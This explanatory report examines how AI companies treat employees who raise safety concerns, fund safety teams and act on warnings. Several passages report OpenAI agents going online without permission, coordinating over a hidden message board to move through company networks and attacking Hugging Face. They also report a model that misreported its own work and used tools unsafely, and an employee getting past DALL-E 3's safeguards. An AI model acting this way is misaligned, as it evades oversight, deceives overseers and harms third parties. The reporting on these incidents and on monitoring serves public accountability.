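Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, tested the company's AI image generator in his own time. In December 2023 he found a way around the safeguards of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model the generator used. Microsoft referred him to OpenAI. He then posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI to withdraw the model, but took it down after Microsoft's legal department told him to.

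In January 2024 he wrote to members of Congress, and in March to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board. He said the company's Copilot Designer tool produced violent and sexualised images from innocent prompts, and that Microsoft should withdraw it until it had better safeguards. Microsoft said it was committed to addressing employees' concerns and had internal channels for them. Within days of him speaking to the press, the company blocked some of the prompts he had complained about.

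Jones was still a Microsoft employee when he criticised a named product, already on sale, to a regulator and the press under his own name. Microsoft pressed him to delete one letter, so its tolerance had limits, but it kept him in his job when he wrote others.

Microsoft was less tolerant of protesters. In 2025 it dismissed several employees who had interrupted company events or occupied its president's office to protest its sales of cloud and AI services to Israel's military. Like Google, it said it had dismissed them for disruption rather than for their opinions.

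### xAI

By February 2026 half of xAI's twelve founders had left, two of them within days of each other. In The Verge's report on the departures, one former employee said that "safety is a dead org at xAI", and another said that Elon Musk was trying to make the company's Grok model more unhinged because he regarded safety as a form of censorship. A few weeks earlier Grok had been producing sexualised pictures of real women and children on request.

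Musk said he had reorganised xAI for speed and that this had meant parting with some people. He also replied that safety was everyone's job, not that of a separate department. The former employees who gave their names were mostly polite about xAI, and those who criticised its safety work stayed anonymous. So there is no good evidence that xAI dismissed anyone for safety dissent, and there is hardly any named dissent by which to judge its tolerance.

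In February 2025 Benjamin De Kraker, an xAI engineer, posted a personal ranking of AI models for coding that placed the forthcoming Grok 3 below some OpenAI models. He says that xAI told him to delete the post or lose his job, and he resigned. The company apparently considered the mention of Grok 3 confidential, although Musk had already talked about the model in public. If De Kraker's account is right, a colleague with doubts about Grok's safeguards could reasonably expect a worse response to posting them.

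### Does the company matter more, or the subject?

| Company | Critic and subject | How they objected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Timnit Gebru, language models | Paper, internal email, conditions for staying | Google ended her employment, calling it a resignation |
| Google | Project Nimbus protesters | Sit-ins | About 50 dismissals |
| Google | DeepMind engineer, sales to Israel | Flyers, emails, petition | Dismissed; tribunal claim |
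| Google | Alex Turner, Pentagon agreement | Internal posts, petition, proposal | No reported punishment; resigned |
| Google | Andreas Kirsch, Pentagon agreement | Named comment to the press | Stayed five months; resigned |
| Meta | Sarah Wynn-Williams, company conduct | Memoir, after leaving | Order to stop promoting it |
| Microsoft | Shane Jones, image generator | Letters to regulator and board, press | Told to delete one letter; kept his job at the time |
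| Microsoft | Protesters over Israel | Disrupted events, sit-in | Dismissals |
| xAI | Benjamin De Kraker, ranking of Grok | Post on X | Resigned after an ultimatum, by his account |

Google's responses to critics on its staff have ranged from firing to apparent indifference, so a single grade for each company would hide most of what happened. Google has the longest list of cases partly because it is a huge employer with a tradition of staff protest. xAI's short list could mean that its staff are content or that they are afraid to speak up.

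Comparing subjects of dissent has a different problem, because the subjects tend to vary by company. Most of the disputes over military work are at Google and Microsoft, while the loudest warnings about extinction come from Anthropic and OpenAI. One of the DeepMind employees Steinhorn interviewed thought that people in the United States worry more about AI's threat to humanity than about contracts with war departments. If so, DeepMind's London staff would have more disputes over military work than OpenAI's San Francisco staff even if both were managed the same way.

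How people objected explains the outcomes better than what they objected to. Two protests at Google opposed specific government contracts. The company dismissed about 50 people over sit-ins, but no one has reported losing a job for signing the April 2026 letter, which had twelve times as many names. Companies tend to tolerate petitions and memos but dismiss people who occupy offices, as most employers would. The DeepMind engineer's case doesn't fit this pattern, since nobody has publicly accused him of obstructing anything.

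### Are abstract warnings safer?

An employee seems to take less risk by saying that AI might kill everyone than by saying that the company should cancel a particular contract, and some of the evidence fits. Neel Nanda's career at Google survived the 2024 letter, and none of these four companies is known to have dismissed anyone for a general warning about extinction. OpenAI's disputed dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister, who had opposed adult mode, may be an example of the greater risk of opposing a specific company decision.

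But Jones and Kirsch attacked something specific in public and stayed employed, and so did the directors and vice-presidents who signed the April letter. Gebru's case also counts against the idea. Her paper was about large language models in general, including other companies', and did not ask Google to cancel anything. It still led to the end of her job, although the conditions she set and the email she sent make it hard to say how much the paper contributed.

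A company also loses little by tolerating objections that won't succeed. Google signed with the Pentagon anyway and didn't act on Turner's proposal. The court brief is better evidence of tolerance, because it made some Pentagon officials hesitate over a contract that Google wanted, and there is no report that Google punished anyone who signed it. But the most prominent signer was Jeff Dean, and Google would have found it hard to explain disciplining the others while sparing him. It might have been less tolerant of a junior engineer who did the same thing alone.

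## Do companies fund the safety teams they announce?

Funding safety work is a harder test of a company's intentions than letting employees criticise it. A company that lets an employee criticise it on a podcast risks some embarrassment. If it gives her team several thousand chips for three months, nobody else can use them to train the next model or serve customers. An engineer who spends the year testing safeguards also isn't building a product.

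A safety team at OpenAI also had to win its case for computing power, or *compute*, several times a year. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the company reassessed compute budgets every quarter and that researchers could request extra "flex" capacity in between.

Dissenters depend on funding too, because they need evidence and a team without chips or staff can't produce much of it.

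### Four measures of funding

| Measure | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of compute | How much training and product work the company gives up | The company chooses the total it divides by, and an old chip does less work than a new one |
| Headcount | How many people work mainly on safety | The company can relabel product staff, or replace experienced people with beginners |
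| Time for testing | How long evaluators have before a launch | Evaluators may spend the time on an early version that differs from the released model |
| Authority to delay a release | Whether the team can make the rest of the company wait | A team may have the power on paper and never dare to use it |

The first two measures are especially hard to interpret when a company is growing. Suppose Halden, the invented company, has 1,000 employees, 20 of them in safety. Over two years it doubles the safety team to 40 while growing to 4,000 employees. Halden can truthfully announce that it has doubled its safety staff, even though a critic could point out that their share of employees has fallen from 2% to 1%. Halden needs more safety researchers if it is training more models, or more dangerous ones, but not every time it hires a salesperson, so the critic's figure isn't automatically the better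 one.

A safety team's authority hardly appears in a budget, though it may cost the company the most. When Ines asked Halden for two engineers and a six-week delay, the engineers' pay would have been trivial next to six weeks of lost sales. A company can spend generously on safety salaries and still refuse the team the authority it most needs.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

The best-known promise of safety funding is in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023). It announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems of controlling superintelligence within four years. OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work.

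The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, and then use "vast amounts of compute" to have it do the research at scale, so hiring more people couldn't make up for a lack of chips.

OpenAI's announcement left some doubt about who would get the compute. Its opening lines mentioned the new team and the 20% in the same sentence, so most readers took the 20% as the team's budget. Further down, OpenAI dedicated the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and expected many teams to contribute. Compute that other teams used for alignment would then also count toward the 20%.

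The promise was useful to OpenAI straight away. The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*, estimated that the pledged compute was potentially worth more than a billion dollars. Leike told the magazine that the team was "a pretty effective retention tool". If he is right, researchers who might have left OpenAI stayed partly because of a promised budget that they didn't get. That would be worse than openly setting a small budget, because people made career decisions based on the promise.

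### What the team received

Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that OpenAI never came close to giving it 20%. The team's regular budget was far smaller, and executives routinely rejected its requests for flex capacity. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not comment.

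The sources withheld their names because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity or both. OpenAI's exit terms made the fear about equity reasonable at the time. The team still did some research, including experiments published in December 2023 in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. But one source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Five of the sources said that the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, who sat on the board, voted to dismiss Sam Altman. Sutskever never came back to work after Altman's return, so the team had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its chips. Another source disputed this and said the team had had these problems from the beginning.

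When the shortage began affects what we can infer from it about dissent. If it mostly came after the vote, OpenAI's leaders may have been punishing a team for what its leader did, or they may simply have stopped hearing from anyone they had to listen to. If it was there from the start, OpenAI announced a budget that it never arranged to provide. Both could be partly true, since the team could have been short of chips from the start and had even fewer after the vote.

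Leike resigned in May 2024 and publicly explained why. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and was sometimes "struggling for compute". According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, he also wanted OpenAI to spend much more of its effort on security, monitoring and preparing for its next models.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and replied that the company needed to keep "elevating our safety work" and that it would be fine if its safety bar delayed releases. Neither Axios nor Kahn reports that they disputed Leike's claim about compute.

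OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Less than one of the promised four years had passed. Bloomberg reported that the company would merge the team into its broader research efforts, according to Fortune (2024).

### How far short was it?

Four people who worked on the team or closely with it told the New Yorker that it had received 1–2% of the company's compute. If OpenAI owed the team 20%, the team got between a twentieth and a tenth of what the company had pledged.

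That calculation works only if both percentages are shares of the same total, and they probably aren't. The pledge was a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, a fixed amount that may have included chips it had ordered but not yet received. The New Yorker's figure is a share of the company's compute, presumably while the team existed. OpenAI was adding chips during those months, so 1% of its compute was a growing amount.

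Even with the correction, OpenAI fell well short of its pledge. If its compute during the team's ten months averaged twice what it had secured by July 2023, 1–2% of that compute would equal 2–4% of the July total, or 10–20% of what was promised. For a 2% share to meet the promise in full, OpenAI's compute would have had to average ten times the July total. Kahn's sources also used the July 2023 total, and they said the team never got anything close to a fifth of it.

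The phrase "over the next four years" is harder to interpret. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%, and the source suggested three possible readings. The table compares each reading with the compute the team reportedly received, ignoring growth in the company's total compute.

| Possible meaning of the pledge | Due in the first year | What 1–2% amounts to |
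|---|---|---|
| 20% in each of four years | 20% | 5–10% of the amount due |
| 5% in each of four years | 5% | 20–40% of the amount due |
| 1% or 2% for three years, then the bulk in the fourth | 1–2% | Roughly the amount due |

If OpenAI meant to provide most of the promised compute in the fourth year, it was on schedule when it dissolved the team. But Leike complained to Murati about the missing compute, and according to the New Yorker, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If she had expected most of the compute to come in the fourth year, she would presumably have told him so.

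A researcher on the team said that most of its compute was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips". Tech Brew reported as fact that the team's 1–2% was on the oldest hardware, but the original claim came from one person and covered only most of the compute. If the sources counted chips to get the 1–2% figure, the team's share of actual computing work would have been even lower.

OpenAI disputes the researchers' belief that it reserved better hardware for work that made money, but it does not deny the 1–2% figure in the passage thezvi quotes. Although the figure comes from people with a grievance, it fits Kahn's reporting from two years earlier, and OpenAI could correct it by publishing the real one. The team probably got between 5% and 20% of what an ordinary reader of the announcement would have expected.

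### The teams that followed

The number of people working on AGI safety at OpenAI also fell, from about 30 to about 16 by August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024) in *Exodus at OpenAI*. He described people "individually giving up" rather than an organised walkout. Kokotajlo had left in April, so he must have relied partly on friends still at the company. His count also leaves out staff who worked on the safety of existing products. OpenAI responded by praising its safety record and scientific approach, but didn't address his numbers.

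Some of those who left OpenAI joined competitors. John Schulman, a co-founder who had led alignment work there, went to Anthropic, as Leike had done. OpenAI lost these researchers, but the number of people working on safety across the industry may not have fallen.

Over the next two years OpenAI closed two more teams and, depending on whom one believes, a third.

| Team | Purpose | Known size | What happened |
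|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Control of AI more capable than people | About 25 | Dissolved May 2024; staff reassigned |
| AGI Readiness | Preparing the company and the world for AGI | No public figure | Dissolved October 2024; staff reassigned |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting OpenAI's mission that AGI should benefit everyone | 7 | Closure reported February 2026; staff reassigned |
| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models | No public figure | Closure reported August 2026; OpenAI denies it |

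Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, resigned in October 2024. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready for AGI, and neither was the world. He didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He left because he wanted more independence and freedom to publish, and he didn't blame a shortage of chips or staff. His departure is therefore weak evidence about funding, though OpenAI chose to disperse his team rather than find it a new leader.

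OpenAI created its Mission Alignment team to promote the company's mission, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls the team the successor to Superalignment, which makes its closure sound like a second abandonment of the same research. But seven people promoting the company's mission could hardly have replaced Superalignment's 25 researchers, who worked on controlling superintelligence. Joshua Achiam, who led Mission Alignment, became OpenAI's "chief futurist" and had left the company by August.

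The dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team is partly about what counts as disbanding. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the company's models attacked Hugging Face. Senior staff in existing teams took over its work on subjects such as biological and cyber risk, and nobody appeared to have lost their job. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that the research leaders for each subject all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

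Both sides accept that different people now lead the work on different risks, but they dispute whether those people still make up a team. Constantin worried that no single team now considers all the risks together. Jain presumably does, but someone overseeing that many subjects may not notice when a modest weakness in one makes another more dangerous. For example, a model that is fairly good at hacking and at evading monitors might worry a team that studied both.

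### Is safety work growing under other names?

OpenAI's defenders say the company can close a team without ending its work. An OpenAI employee who works on alignment and posts as roon wrote in April 2026 that alignment was among the company's "largest and most compute rich research programs". He said that OpenAI usually dissolves a team because of the people in it rather than the work. He was in a position to know, but he was defending his own team and gave no figures.

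Kokotajlo, a harsh critic, supports part of this. He told Goldman that some former Superalignment staff had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. This is probably true, since a critic and a loyal employee agree on it.

roon and thezvi might disagree about whether the research that replaced Superalignment is the right work. roon listed research on deceptive behaviour, on getting models to confess to misconduct, and on supervising their chains of thought, and said this was as relevant to existential risk as anything Superalignment had done. thezvi thinks most of it improves current and near-future models, and that it isn't a serious plan for superintelligence. But the original team also meant to begin with existing models, so this objection applies equally to its 2023 plan. thezvi accepts this, and suggests that Superalignment may have been "always fake" in that sense.

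When the New Yorker asked to interview OpenAI's researchers on "existential safety", a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." The reply shows that the representative didn't recognise the phrase, or didn't want to. It isn't evidence of how many chips the alignment team uses, although critics have made much of it. Altman's answer is more worrying. He told the magazine that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", which is vague given that the company had once promised a fifth of its compute to safety.

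OpenAI may have kept the literal pledge by now, because the pledge was a share of its 2023 compute, and its compute has grown a great deal since. If the company has 20 times as much today, 20% of the July 2023 amount is only 1% of the current total. An alignment programme as large as roon describes could easily use that much, and the four years don't end until July 2027. OpenAI could add up and publish what its teams have used. Even if the total met the pledge, OpenAI would still have failed the team it named in the announcement, at the time when that team was asking for chips.

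OpenAI did publish one figure in August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that monitoring the company's models takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. *Inference* means running a model, as opposed to training it. Automated detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute.

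This 20% is a share of the compute used by the monitored activity, so it isn't comparable to the 20% in the pledge. If that activity used a quarter of all OpenAI's compute, monitoring would use 5% of the total, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed the fraction. The spending also has a different purpose, because monitoring catches bad behaviour in existing models, while the research promised in 2023 was about how to control much stronger ones.

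The same announcement contains better evidence that OpenAI will give something up. The company paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. It said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In an interview that thezvi quotes, Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that the company had also "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring.

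OpenAI had strong commercial reasons for the pause. Its models had just broken into another company's systems, and a second attack could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation. The pause is good evidence that OpenAI will pay to prevent the kind of accident it has just had. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI will fund the kind of research Leike's team was doing, which may bring benefits only with superintelligence.

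### Who can say no

In July 2026 OpenAI also reorganised its safety teams, putting them under Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left during the reorganisation. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

Chen's reasoning is sensible, because a team that sees a model only when it is nearly finished can recommend a delay or a patch but can't easily change the design. Tomek Korbak had studied why the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra models became harder to monitor. A safety researcher who attended the first design meeting would have had a better chance of preventing that change than one who received the finished model.

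Critics in The Next Web predicted less independence, since a safety team inside research has less power to delay a product than one that reports separately. A safety lead who wants to stop a training run may now have to persuade an executive who is also responsible for the research that would suffer. A separate team can take its objection to someone without that responsibility. Chen's arrangement should help least when researchers and safety staff want different things.

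OpenAI's new monitoring rules give safety staff some power. When the monitoring system raises a top-priority alarm, staff from the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they must pause the activity. OpenAI describes this as something it expects of those teams, not something they have to request. But the rule covers a model's activity during a security emergency, and the same staff may still be unable to postpone a launch.

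OpenAI may also have fewer experienced people to raise safety objections. Besides Heidecke, it lost its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams, all within a few weeks in the summer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that one source saw the wider wave of executive departures as an overdue removal of weak leaders. Even if that source is right, new leaders need time to learn which objections their bosses will take seriously.

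### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

People know about OpenAI's shortfall because OpenAI promised a number. Its three main American rivals haven't made a similarly prominent promise about compute, so there is no promise to check them against, and they may not give safety research any more compute than OpenAI does. Anthropic might give alignment research 10% of its compute or 1%, and an outsider couldn't tell which from its publications, because some important papers need little compute and some projects that use a lot of it fail.

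Anthropic isn't known to regularly publish figures for its safety staff or safety compute. It names several safety teams and their leaders, such as Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, and publishes much of their research. American accounting rules don't require companies to disclose how much of their research spending goes to safety, or define what counts as safety spending.

Google DeepMind's main AGI safety team reported in August 2024 that it had grown by 39% the year before and by 37% so far that year. These figures suggest real hiring, but without DeepMind's overall growth rate for the same period, readers can't tell whether the team was growing faster than the company. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports its research spending as a single total, with no separate figure for safety.

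In 2023 Meta said that around 40,000 people worked on "safety and security", but this figure can mislead because it covered the company's social networks, including the reviewers who remove harmful posts from Facebook and Instagram. Meta isn't known to publish a count of people who study the dangers of its AI models, and it broke up its Responsible AI team in 2023.

Any of these companies could publish the percentage of its computing hours that went to safety each quarter, with separate figures for alignment research, testing and monitoring. Competitors would learn almost nothing about its models from these figures. The disclosure would be informative for employees, since people on a safety team know how many chips they had and could tell immediately if the company's figure was wrong.

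## Do internal warnings change decisions?

Months before OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees warned top executives by email that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The New York Times saw the messages, and Business Standard published a shortened version of the Times story as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

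The two employees had no trouble reaching people with power, whereas official reporting channels mostly help people get a complaint past a manager who would rather not hear it.

### Where a report goes

Since April 2024, OpenAI has had an anonymous, 24-hour Integrity Line for employees who don't want to approach a manager, human resources, or the compliance or legal staff. OpenAI (2026) described the arrangement in January, when it published a revised Raising Concerns Policy. The policy covers worries about AI safety as well as breaches of the law or company rules, and it forbids retaliation.

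OpenAI's compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible breaches. The company says it may also share "certain issues" with the Audit Committee of its board, but doesn't say which ones. The two employees who wrote about monitoring don't seem to have accused anyone of a breach. They thought the company was being careless, and OpenAI doesn't say in its summary of the policy who would look into a concern like that. A complaint about weak security could also go to the security team it criticises. That team later asked three colleagues to unlock their personal phones, which may discourage people from confiding in it.

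Anthropic's channel is narrower and covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company will put in place as its models become more dangerous. Under the 2025 version, staff could anonymously report suspected breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who also approves decisions to train or release models. Anthropic promised to protect staff who made reports from retaliation, and to create a way to pass complaints about the officer's own conduct to board members. Anthropic (2026) now lists a separate policy on reporting breaches and preventing retaliation.

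The officer may have approved the decision an employee is complaining about. The route to the board should help, but only if somebody recognises that the complaint concerns the officer as well as the engineers who carried out the decision.

Google says it has safe channels for raising concerns and strict rules against retaliation, and Microsoft says it has internal channels too. Both were replying to press reports about unhappy employees, and neither explained in its reply who reads a complaint or who can act on it.

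### What the ratings measure

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compared the published safety frameworks of 12 companies with established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Raters scored each company on 65 weighted criteria and supported each score with quoted passages and reasons. On the criterion for speak-up culture, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, each scored 90%, while OpenAI scored 25%. Anthropic was the only company to promise not to use non-disparagement clauses in ways that could discourage people from raising safety concerns in public.

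OpenAI's low score of 25% covers only its safety framework, so it isn't a good measure of how safe a worried employee would be. The raters found anonymity and protection from retaliation missing from the framework, but OpenAI offers both in its Raising Concerns Policy. The framework refers employees to that policy without repeating its protections. The raters also warn that what companies do may not match their written commitments.

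The same study puts OpenAI ahead of Anthropic on some other criteria.

| What the framework provides | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Protection for staff who speak up | 90% | 25% |
| A senior executive responsible for risk | 75% | 0% |
| People whose role is to challenge management | 25% | 50% |
| A board committee that oversees risk | 25% | 90% |

On paper, Anthropic does more to protect people who report concerns, while OpenAI has more people who are supposed to question management's decisions. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence about a model's dangers and makes recommendations, though the company's leaders can decide without it. The board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse the leaders' decisions, and that power is more useful for changing a launch decision than a hotline for reporting concerns.

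Anthropic scored 49%, OpenAI 35%, Meta 15% and Google DeepMind 12% for risk governance as a whole, which includes all four of these criteria. The low scores mean that Google DeepMind and Meta put little in their frameworks about who may overrule whom. They may still have good arrangements that they haven't described there.

A framework doesn't show whether employees trust the channels. To find out, a company could ask staff in an anonymous survey where they would take a concern, whether they would expect punishment, and whether they think anything would change. Outside reviewers may also hear things that managers don't. Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees sometimes tell a reviewer about breaches they have kept from senior management.

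Anthropic's 2025 policy committed the company to an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures. A reviewer could confirm that the officer had received a warning and handled it as the procedures required without assessing whether the warning was right.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The two emails are unusually good evidence because the employees wrote them before the attack and journalists have read them. The claim that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards has weaker support, since it comes only from the employees, who spoke anonymously because they weren't authorised to discuss the matter.

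OpenAI's reply was general and did not contradict the emails. According to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times article, the spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for them. He added that OpenAI recognised it had to improve its safety work faster and had slowed some of its AI development.

OpenAI's executives reportedly responded to the employees' concern about monitoring by talking about the release schedule, which is no reason to think the monitoring was good enough. They may have given better reasons in person or in messages the newspaper didn't see.

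*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes other warnings, based on a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. In late May, an internal team saw agents going online without permission and leaving messages on an improvised message board. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents using the board to move through the company's network. On-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI wrote that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier.

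On 27 June the monitoring raised an alarm, and the people who received it let the test run without an executive having to overrule anyone. The two employees were worried about poor monitoring, but better monitoring wouldn't have prevented the attack if staff had kept responding to alarms this way. The executives' insistence on speed may have made the on-call staff reluctant to stop a test, though no published evidence shows that it did.

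OpenAI has since begun requiring staff to pause an activity if they can't disprove a top-priority alarm about it within 30 minutes. That rule would probably have stopped the June test if the alarm had counted as top priority. This is the clearest change in how OpenAI handles such warnings, and it came after the break-in at another company, not after the emails. Tomek Korbak, who worked on the investigation, lost his job that autumn, and he and OpenAI disagree about why.

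News stories about ignored warnings are biased because reporters look for warnings that came true. Suppose staff at Halden, the invented company, send 60 warnings in a year and managers act on 45. An accident follows one of the other 15, and a reporter obtains the email. The headline "Halden ignored warning" would be accurate, but it would leave out the 45 warnings that managers acted on. A company that ignored all 60 and had no accident would get no headline. Outsiders don't know how many similar emails OpenAI's executives received in those months or what they did about the others.

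### Years of complaints about security

The emails fit a longer pattern, however. Five people told Reuters that OpenAI staff had been raising security concerns since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Staff took these concerns to top leaders and the board. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

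One complaint was that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The code's size and tangled structure may once have deterred spies, but AI agents can now search it quickly. OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls.

These accounts support Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that OpenAI's security was too weak, unless he is one of the five. They don't show why the company dismissed him.

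They also show that reaching the board isn't enough. An employee who brings a complaint to a manager can hope that someone higher up will take it more seriously, but these employees had already tried the people at the top.

OpenAI eventually restricted access to sensitive work. In August 2026, Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees product development, also moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to improving its security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. He did so nearly four years after the earliest complaints but only weeks after the Hugging Face attack, so the attack is the more likely cause. The complaints may still have helped the engineers decide where to start.

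When Reuters asked OpenAI about the employees' view that management hadn't acted, a spokeswoman, Elana Widmann, said the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the programme "identifying risks and responding decisively". Those presumably included the discovery of a recording device in an executive meeting room in October, though former employees told Reuters the bugging hadn't surprised them. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April, blames competition. He wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

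Independent security researchers told the Times that OpenAI had at first disregarded their warnings too. They said they had found flaws exposing employees' internal communications, the company's code and users' chats. Pusateri said the company acts on such reports immediately, which conflicts with the researchers' account of these flaws. If the researchers are right, OpenAI was slow to respond even to warnings from people who didn't work there, which points to haste or disorganisation more than to hostility towards dissenters.

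Employees also told the newspaper that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made most everyday security decisions, and that Sam Altman wasn't deeply involved. So an employee who wanted to change one of those decisions would have done better to persuade Brockman or Stuckey than Altman.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, the day before the Times story, OpenAI announced that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also worse at stopping to ask permission during tasks, and sometimes used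 outside tools when that might be unsafe.

OpenAI confirmed that its model Astra "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Astra was better than OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, so the company gave up something valuable by shelving it.

The loss was smaller than it might have been. A day later OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol, an update of a different model, at a fifth of Astra's price, The Straits Times reported. Customers may also be unwilling to pay for an agent that misleads them about its work. And after the summer's attacks, OpenAI had good reason to fear what another disobedient model might do.

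OpenAI had already commented for the Times article, so it presumably knew a damaging story was coming. That could explain why it announced the cancellation that day, but not why it would abandon a model it was about to sell.

Safety findings clearly changed this decision, but it's less clear that anyone dissented. Testing models is these researchers' job, and reporting a bad result is dissent only if somebody wants to launch anyway. Jain described test results and didn't mention any disagreement. If everyone agreed once they saw the scores, the case shows that OpenAI's tests can stop a launch, but not that an employee who disagreed with management could have stopped one.

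The researchers may have succeeded where the two employees hadn't because they could point to scores that had fallen since the previous model, while the employees' emails were about something that hadn't happened yet. Safety staff may also have had more influence by September, because Mark Chen had promised them an earlier role in decisions about models and launches. Or the July attack may have frightened the executives. If fear was the main reason, executives may be less likely to act on the next warning once memories of July have faded.

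Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI a fair bit of credit for the cancellation but objects that a private company shouldn't decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. This is also a problem for dissenters, because even the Safety and Security Committee, which can overrule OpenAI's executives, is part of the company's board.

### Anthropic's revised policy and its pause

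Three new versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect within about ten weeks in 2026: 3.2 on 29 April, 3.3 on 26 May and 3.4 on 8 July. With each one, Anthropic published a redline, a copy marked to show the changes. This is a useful habit. The raters who scored the 12 frameworks complained that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adjustment from a retreat unless companies record and explain their changes.

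Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the board had to approve revisions, and the company consulted its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. An employee who disliked a revision could have tried to persuade either of them. The redlines show which words changed, but not who, if anyone, argued against a change or whether Anthropic rewrote a clause as a result.

The September posts by Anthropic staff members Evan Hubinger, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton were about the danger from AI, not the wording of the policy, so they don't show that staff influenced these revisions.

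The anonymous channel wouldn't have been much use to an objector either, because it exists for reporting breaches. Suppose a company drops a rule requiring two weeks of testing before a launch. Under the old policy, an employee could have reported a launch after one week as a breach, but under the new one she has nothing to report. If she still thinks the launch is dangerous, she has to win an argument about what the policy should say. Every company that writes its own safety rules has this problem, whether it tightens or loosens them.

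Anthropic could publish a short list of the main objections to each revision, without names, and explain why it accepted or rejected them. It already keeps a similar record for its research goals. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives goals that the company has completed or substantially changed. One goal, set in February, was to build an internal method for finding ways around Anthropic's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic says it finished on 6 October, nearly three months early. Employees who worked on the project can check that claim against what they know, and they could check a list of objections the same way.

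On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with the pace of development, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Many safety dissenters would welcome the decision. Holding back products is expensive, and Anthropic had been a listed company for less than two weeks.

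But Amodei had signed the July letter asking for the means to slow AI development. A chief executive who already wants to slow down doesn't need dissenters to persuade him, so the pause is weak evidence that they could. A company that pauses general release may also still use its new models internally, where outsiders can see the least.

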